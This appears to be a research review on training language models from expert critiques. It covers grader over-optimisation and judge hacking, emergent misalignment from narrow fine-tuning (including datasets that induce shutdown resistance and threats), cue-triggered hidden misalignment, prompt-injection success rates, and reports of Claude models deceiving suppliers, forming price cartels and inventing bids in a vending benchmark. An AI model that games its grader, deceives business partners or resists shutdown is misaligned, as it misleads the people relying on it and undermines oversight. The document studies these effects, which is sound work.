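Users comment on many answers, but most are not experts and some are wrong. A specialist's comments are more reliable but much scarcer, since no specialist could read the 100,000 or more answers a model may generate during reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton therefore use expert comments to train a grader, which then scores the model's answers in the expert's place.

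### Training in rounds

The grader starts as a copy of the policy with instructions for grading. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy trains with GRPO against the grader's scores.
2. Training stops when the expert's own scores for the policy's answers begin to fall.
3. The expert comments on answers that the policy writes at this point.
4. These comments update the grader, and the policy continues training.

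The fine-tuned graders described below were robust enough to skip the second step, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals.

A stronger model stood in for the human expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 criticised each story and scored it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

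Ye and Benton measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

```
share = ( score with the method − score before training )
      / ( score with direct expert grading − score before training )
```

The expert gave all these scores. Direct expert grading, in which the expert scores every answer during training, raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap for stories means a gain of about 14 points. The table also shows how many fewer expert-graded answers each method needed than direct grading.

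| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved grader | 8% | 39% |
| Better prompt for the policy, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Grader with an updated prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, fewer comments | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, more comments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

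### Putting the comments in a prompt

The easiest way to update the grader is to change its prompt. The expert model read ten stories, with both its own comments and the grader's, and wrote a rubric explaining what to look for and how to score it. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way and kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's on 800 other stories. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation.

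Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the gain came in the first round. For research plans, they did no better than the unimproved grader. Haiku 4.5 may already have learned most of what the rubrics contained.

Comments can also improve the policy's own prompt, as in Feedback Descent. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts, diagnoses problems in words, and proposes and tests new prompts. In the paper's own tests, this method beat GRPO with far fewer attempts. In Ye and Benton's comparison, a prompt optimiser of this kind had hundreds to thousands of expert-graded answers. It did not improve stories, and on plans it recovered less of the gap than training against the unimproved grader did.

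### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning teaches the grader to write the expert's full critique and score. Fine-tuning on too few examples made the grader agree with the expert less than it had before training, so even the smallest version for stories began with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 per round. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round.

These numbers are small compared with the roughly 150,000 graded stories that direct grading took, but a twentieth of that is still 7,500. The annotators in the ILF experiments needed 27 minutes to comment on and correct one short program. At that rate, 7,500 comments would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

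The expert may not have to give scores, though. Ye and Benton also trained graders by context distillation, with the expert's assessment in the teacher's prompt. One version of the prompt included the comments, the score and the reasoning about the score, while another included only the comments. Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap, so adding the score and the reasoning about it made no measurable difference. This is convenient because people often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 61 or 64 points.

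Scores without comments worked much worse. A grader trained only to predict the expert's scores had as much training data as the largest fine-tuned version, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Song and colleagues similarly found that a policy learned less from a verdict alone than from a critique. However, the score-only grader also gave its scores without writing out its reasoning first, which may have made it easier to exploit.

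An experiment at Meta helps separate these two explanations. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to match the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Some graders first learned to imitate the larger model's written reasoning, while others reasoned before scoring but had learned only from its scores. The two 4B graders agreed with the larger model almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. Yet policies trained against the graders that had seen only scores became over-optimised, while policies trained against the others kept earning higher scores from the larger model. Access to the expert's reasons therefore seems to matter in its own right, and testing agreement before policy training can fail to reveal the difference.

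### How over-optimisation happens

Over-optimisation is the characteristic side effect of this approach. It damages the task that the feedback was about, while overgeneralisation and forgetting mostly affect other requests.

Ye and Benton explain why an imperfect grader helps at first. For a small training step of size η,

```
change in expert's score ≈ η · average of A_grader(x, y) · R_expert(x, y)
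```

Here A_grader is the advantage computed from the grader's scores, and R_expert is the expert's score. Since the advantages for each prompt average zero, the change is positive whenever the two sets of scores are positively correlated.

That correlation holds only for the answers the policy currently writes. Suppose the expert gives a policy's plain stories 40, its vivid ones 60 and its rambling ones 5. The grader gives the same scores to the plain and vivid stories but gives the rambling ones 90. Only one story in 200 rambles at first, so the correlation is still high, at 0.83. The table shows the best policy for the grader's scores under the penalised objective behind DPO. Lowering β, the weight on the penalty, has roughly the same effect as training for longer.

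| | Plain | Vivid | Rambling | Grader's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 50 | 50 |
| β = 20 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 56 | 53 |
| β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 63 | 50 |
| β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 84 | 16 |

The expert's average score rises slightly and then collapses, while the grader's keeps rising. Ye and Benton saw similar collapses. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories had become extremely long and switched between languages. The drops were more sudden with Haiku 4.5. Their formula usually predicted further gains while the expert's score was falling.

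In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on school mathematics problems with known answers, against judges that could not see those answers. The judges accepted more and more of the model's answers, but its accuracy showed no detectable gain, even early in training. With a 3-billion-weight judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A 7-billion-weight judge was harder to fool, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

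### Why it is hard to reverse

Fresh comments help because they cover the policy's new mistakes. In the example, an expert who reads 100 stories before training will probably see no rambling ones, but at β = 10 about 15 in 100 will ramble. Ye and Benton tested this by training the original Qwen3-8B again against graders from different rounds. Training against the second-round or third-round grader recovered the full gap, but training against the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not.

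Correcting the grader doesn't automatically correct the policy, because rewards can only reinforce good stories that the policy still writes. At β = 2.5, only about one story in 1,600 would be vivid, so almost every group of eight would contain only rambling ones. Even with a perfect grader, such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed this difficulty over four rounds with a small model. When training continued from an over-optimised policy, the policy did not recover, even with new preference data and a new reward model each round. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original policy each round and train the reward model on the data from all rounds. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

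Restarting discards whatever the policy has learned, so Ye and Benton try to stop training early instead. This can work. With their fine-tuned graders, they kept training the same policy from one round to the next, and it still recovered most or all of the gap. But over-optimisation began at different points in different runs, and each check takes more of the expert's time.

### Choosing which tokens a judge learns from

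Expert comments can also train a judge through self-distillation. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges that name some criteria, compare two answers and pick the better one. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which people explained each preference in a sentence or two. As in SDPO, only the self-teacher sees this explanation.

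The explanation has the largest effect where the judge names its criteria. Hong and colleagues describe this effect by the change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

```
H(p) = −Σ_i p(i) · log p(i)
shift = H(student) − H(self-teacher)
```

If the student is evenly split between four criteria and the self-teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.17, a shift of +1.22. In a real example, the explanation described what an answer "correctly includes", and the self-teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97. Shifts can also be negative. When judging a story, the student gave "Originality" 0.83, but the explanation focused on verifiable facts, and the self-teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

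Hong and colleagues suspect that large positive shifts make the judge memorise one wording, while negative shifts keep several suitable criteria available. They therefore train only on the 30% of positions with the lowest shifts. The table compares this method with ordinary self-distillation and with a version of GRPO that rewards only correct verdicts, for judges with 30 billion weights.

| Training | Average on two benchmarks | Chat | Mathematics | Stories chosen by the judge |
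|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, verdict only | 80.3 | 74.1 | 87.4 | 55.6 |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 80.2 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 82.5 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 63.2 |

The chat column comes from one benchmark and the mathematics column from the other. The written explanations helped most where the choice of criteria matters. Rewarding the verdict worked better on these mathematics questions, where the main criterion is obvious. Leaving out a random 70% of positions gave an average of 79.6, and keeping the highest shifts gave 79.2, so the gain depends on which positions remain. However, 70% did best of several percentages the researchers compared on the same benchmarks, so the result may slightly overstate the gain.

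For the last column, another model wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, the judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winner with a reference answer. Choosing among eight ordinary responses is much easier for a judge than staying reliable while a policy trains against it for hundreds of steps. Hong and colleagues did not train a policy this way, so it is unknown whether their judge resists over-optimisation.

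### Would it work with human experts?

No human gave any of the feedback in Ye and Benton's experiments, which is their main limitation. Claude Opus is not perfectly consistent, since Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points. But it writes long critiques without getting tired, and its criteria may be easier than a person's for another language model to learn. This seems especially likely for Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same developer. The experiments also cover only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

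A stand-in expert can also be fooled. Liu and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring policy and found that it had learned to deceive language-model judges without giving better answers. It deceived both gpt-oss-120b, the stand-in expert, and GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. Ye and Benton define true quality by the expert model's scores, so a policy that deceived this model would count as a success.

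Two other projects trained graders on HelpSteer3's human comments. These comments concern other models' answers, so neither project tested the full loop of training and fresh feedback. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 30% of graders' correct verdicts typically came with flawed critiques, because a grader that picks between two answers is often right by luck. They rewarded a grader for making the same main points as the human comment, and trained a second model to estimate this reward where no comment existed. The second model stayed accurate only if they kept updating it as the grader changed. A policy trained against the resulting grader won 52% of comparisons with a policy trained against a grader trained only on verdicts, and lost 39%.

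*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 12,000 pairs that had human comments with 48,000 that had only a preference label. Its graders improved with more comments. A policy trained against one of them scored 21.4 on creative writing, compared with 19.2 for a policy trained against a verdict-only grader and 15.2 before training. In both projects, language models judged the policies' writing, and the policies trained for only 100 steps, which may be too few for over-optimisation to appear.

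## Narrow training data with broad effects in experiments

Most methods for training on written feedback turn it into a small set of answers or preference pairs about one behavior. Several research groups have found that fine-tuning on small, narrow datasets can change how a model answers unrelated requests. These findings are only indirect evidence about feedback, because the experiments involved no critiques and mostly used demonstrations, which are prompts with answers for the model to imitate. The findings apply most directly to fine-tuning on revised answers. Preference pairs and self-distillation might have weaker or different side effects.

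### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the users don't ask for insecure code and the assistant doesn't warn them about it. After training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

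The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers.

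Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, the answers contain the same insecure code, but the users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the usual questions. The insecure code therefore seems to cause broad misalignment mainly when nothing in the request justifies it.

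Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in four large models, including Qwen3.5-397B.

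The results are less clear for smaller models. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B, the original contrast disappeared, with 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. Other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, affects models of this size more strongly.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broad misalignment in a model that had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) during Anthropic's production training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, some of this misalignment remained in certain contexts after later training on human preferences. This case is the closest to training against a grader, and it suggests that a policy that learns to exploit its grader may get worse at other things as well as the graded task.

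### Side effects of harmless data

Harmless training data can also have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes another result by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it came from that century. Their work also includes a dataset of 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this mixture and asked the model its name in the same unusual format as the 90 answers, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time.

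In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on popular preferences had no such effect. This result is especially relevant to feedback because much of users' feedback is about taste.

Training data can also mislead a model through what they leave out. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples, the user asks the assistant to confirm a proposed answer. The answer is always right, so the assistant always agrees. After training, the model was better at mathematics, but it also confirmed more wrong answers, including ones it could correct when asked directly. This happened most often in mathematics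 and less often with capital cities and medical advice. Feedback from users who mostly comment when they are right could have the same gap.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues released 6,575 more in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a project from the AI research lab Transluce. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and answers, and training on it makes a model show one of eight behaviors more often. The behaviors include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and writing as if it were the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

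To measure an effect, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the fine-tuned model's answers to at least 75 test prompts. A dataset qualified if the average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning and at least three answers showed the behavior. This is a low threshold, and many of the effects are modest. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers repeated the training.

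The effects often carry over to other models, though. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models with 1 to 14 billion weights, 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect automated auditors had correctly predicted and 53% for those that every auditor got wrong.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether machine learning researchers could predict the effects. Participants read examples from 64 of the datasets and chose one of the eight behaviors for each dataset they saw. Ye and colleagues excluded four participants who failed an attention check, leaving 21 participants and 168 predictions. Because many datasets cause several behaviors, they counted a prediction as correct if the dataset caused the chosen behavior at all. The second row of the table uses the stricter rule they had originally planned.

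| Counted as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior it was made to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% is partly due to a good default answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not pick the intended behavior, it usually picked resisting shutdown, which 67% of these datasets cause. Always giving that answer would have been right more often than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on these datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer.

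The collection shows that harmless-looking data can have surprising effects, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers searched for datasets with these effects. They also mention one case from practice, in which a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### Linking two behaviors through documents

A side effect may depend on what a model was trained on before the feedback. Hahm, Jin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) with fictitious characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 documents about Ducky, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that explain science in the rubber-duck style and don't mention friendship.

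After both stages, the model urged users to let their friendships fade, but neither stage alone had this effect. Across three characters and two models, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after both stages, and in none after either stage alone. Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioral coupling.

The link was fairly specific. After Qwen3.5-9B was fine-tuned on a different behavior, such as explaining science like a teacher, the linked behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the matching behavior. But the model may have learned some of this specificity from the documents. For a character that loves owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents state that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

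Links can also form chains. The researchers added documents about a second character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. A system prompt asking for the rubber-duck style alone produced advice against friendships in 45% of answers, so a developer could look for some links without any training.

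Feedback asking for more playful explanations could therefore bring out other traits that a model has learned to associate with playful characters. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work on a more realistic pair of traits, which found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. In their own experiments, they reduced the second behavior to 0% by first training the model against it, using a method related to DPO that needs only rejected answers. To do this, a developer would have to know which behavior to look for.

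### Persona, ordinary learning or geometry

One explanation is that training changes the persona, the kind of character the model plays. A model learns many characters from its training text, and new data are evidence about which one the assistant is. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than malicious. If a careful assistant writes insecure code without a warning 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time, two such examples make it about 96% likely that the assistant is malicious. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, both characters would provide it, so the odds stay the same, which fits the educational control well.

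A second explanation treats the effect as ordinary learning from data. A model trained on bad answers gives bad answers to similar prompts, where similarity depends on how the model represents them internally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measure this with the model's activations h, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt:

```
distance = 1 − cosine( h(test prompt), average h(training prompts) )
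```

The third explanation is geometric. Behaviors correspond to directions in the space of activations or weights, and a step that serves one behavior can also move the model towards another. As with likelihood displacement, a small training step changes the log-probability of a misaligned answer roughly in proportion to

```
g_misaligned · g_data
```

Here g_misaligned is the gradient of that log-probability, and g_data is the gradient of the log-probability of the training answers.

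These explanations predict different patterns. If the model becomes an evil character, misalignment should be about as common far from the training data as close to it. If the effect is ordinary learning, misalignment should become rarer as the distance grows. If all misaligned models share one direction, removing the direction found in one of them should also reduce misalignment in the others.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The farther a prompt was from the training data before fine-tuning, the less harmful the answers were afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What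 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also used prompts to tell models without fine-tuning to act evil. The correlation between harm and distance then averaged close to zero (−0.08), which they see as evidence against the persona explanation. However, it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was about the same whether the harm came from fine-tuning or from the prompt.

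The results were evidence against a single shared direction. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the one for insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%. Format also mattered, as rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the misalignment rate on average.

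Similarity between directions is also a poor guide to side effects when a model is steered without training. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added directions for various behaviors to a model's activations and measured the effect on 67 behaviors. The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, but side effects often aren't. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

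Other evidence supports the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers also searched for web pages connected to these features and found stories about villains.

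Nadaf extracted a similar set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing its activations when the speaker was described as reckless with those when the speaker was described as careful. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones changed nothing. But with the extracted directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior, so the intervention may simply have blocked learning from the data.

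Nadaf proposes another test, spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects. This should weaken the broad effect if it is a by-product of learning one task, but strengthen it if the data are evidence about a character, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be bad in general. Spreading the data over four subjects increased misalignment, but this can't rule out Li and colleagues' explanation, because data on more subjects are also closer to more of the test questions.

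Any new persona seems to be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked fine-tuned models whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit them better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they also gave many harmful answers. A combination of the first two explanations seems most plausible, in which training brings out a character mainly in contexts that resemble the data.

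### Stopping early or penalising change

The simplest remedy is to train for less time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. Across all runs that led to misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill on average and 75% in the worst case. A checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significantly different from the secure-code model's, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

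Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods that use a small set of examples of good behavior, such as about 300 helpful and harmless answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep its other answers aligned. The simplest method mixes the good examples into the training data. Another penalises change on them:

```
loss = average of −log π( answer | prompt ) on the new task
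     + λ · average KL divergence between π and π_ref on the good examples
```

Mixing in good examples didn't help, and slightly reduced alignment on other questions. Giving those examples more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the new behavior. The KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers were best at preserving alignment while the model still learned the new behavior. Every method involved some trade-off between the two, and with a larger λ the model stays more aligned but learns less of the new behavior.

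In the experiment with greatest common divisors, the good examples were corrections of users' mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty again did well, but a method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with the good examples did best. The margins of error were wide, and the results of the original mathematics training also varied a lot from run to run.

The choice of good examples matters at least as much as the method. Corrections of mistakes about common divisors prevented the model from agreeing with false claims on that topic, but more distant examples did not. This result supports C3PO's use of near-scope prompts in its preserving losses, although it also means developers have to guess where side effects will appear.

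### Explaining the unwanted trait in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, then remove it after training. The method doesn't need extra examples. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues wanted to teach a model to write in capital letters, using answers in capitals that were also in Spanish. They trained it with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

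Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Fine-tuning pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, the push drops from 0.99 to 0.10. Capital letters are still unlikely with the instruction, so the model keeps learning to use them. The method is roughly the opposite of context distillation, which trains a model to keep the effect of a prompt after the prompt is removed.

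The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviors. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop in misalignment from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The content of the instruction matters, since a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code didn't have this effect.

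In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues tested a case closer to everyday feedback. The training signal favored answers that were both playful and brief, but they wanted only the playfulness. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training but hardly any briefer. A developer who notices that revised answers are also shorter could add the same instruction.

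Inoculation depends on a prompt that brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to do this in experiments on emergent misalignment, possibly because the model refuses harmful instructions. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Some remedies may hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was given a system prompt to format them as a Python string. In another experiment, the training data were 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned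 when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers worked better, reducing GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.41% even with the Python format, though this was still above the rate without the format. In the educational control, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions contained a similar classroom explanation.

Inoculation can also create cues that trigger the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler when tested without this instruction, but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

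Training on-policy, on the model's own answers, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With the same prompt at test time, 21.6% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned if another model had written the lies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers with similar or opposite prompts. Methods that train a model on its own answers, such as SDPO, might therefore leave fewer hidden effects than fine-tuning on another model's revisions, but none of these experiments tested SDPO.

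## Side effects of narrow training at AI companies

Controlled experiments show that narrow data can change a model broadly, but released models go through much larger and more varied training. GPT-4o's sycophancy suggested that side effects can persist through such training. In 2026, Anthropic and Google each described another case from their own training. Anthropic also described the opposite problem, in which training corrected a model's behavior in one kind of test but changed little else.

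### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Part of its training was meant to improve its business skills and make it robust against adversarial agents, other AI programs that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. The company therefore left the training out of Opus 4.8.

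The company was explaining Opus 4.8's results on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.7 had used deceptive practices and formed price cartels. It found no clear instances of such behavior in Opus 4.8, but the new model fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

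Opus 4.8 was also generally more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack figures in the table are for models that reason before acting, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
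| Vending-Bench balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Attack succeeds on tool use, 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Attack succeeds on coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Attack succeeds on coding, 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Attack succeeds on computer use, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Attack succeeds on computer use, 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Attack succeeds on browser use, per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |

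The largest increase was in computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop. That test has only 14 cases, so the rise from 7.1% to 50.0% means seven successful attacks instead of one. Even with safeguards, single attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 (5.1%) than against Opus 4.7 (0.6%). The browser test favors Opus 4.8 because professional testers developed its attacks against Opus 4.7.

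Anthropic attributes the scams and poor deals to the missing training, but doesn't make the same claim about prompt injection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes that link in *Claude Opus 4.8*, where he strongly suspects that the lack of practice against adversaries made the model easier to trick in general. This is plausible, because resisting a scam and resisting a hidden instruction both require distrust of what others write. But Opus 4.8 also less often mistook harmless text for an attack, so it may have become less suspicious for some other reason.

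Removing the training may not explain all of the lost money either. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled the model's context more often, so it had to replace more of its earlier notes with summaries and lost more information. At high effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort, but its balance was still 47% lower.

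### Did the business training cause the dishonesty?

Anthropic gives the business training as an example of a training environment. This term usually means a set of tasks in which a model's actions are scored for reinforcement learning, so the training signal was probably a score. If the score depended on profit, lying to a supplier may have raised it. The case would then resemble over-optimisation more than emergent misalignment.

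Ye and colleagues call the training data a dataset and say the discovery came after the model was deployed. Anthropic's short account gives neither detail. It also includes no figures comparing models trained with and without the business tasks, which would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic makes such comparisons in other investigations and may have based its conclusion here on one.

The improvement in the next model is weaker evidence. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to mention flaws in its own code. In another test, overconfidence fell tenfold. These results fit the explanation, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

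Results from other Claude models complicate this account. Andon Labs had already found deceptive business practices in Opus 4.6, the version before Opus 4.7, and in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

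Anthropic had announced in May that it was working on new training to improve business ability without the misbehavior. Later models may have received a version of this training that still encouraged dishonesty. Or more capable models may produce profitable lies even without special business training, in which case removing one set of tasks would not be a lasting fix.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

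Google's case concerns the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers use other models to monitor this reasoning because the text often shows that a model is about to take a shortcut, which is a form of reward hacking. For example, the model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them.

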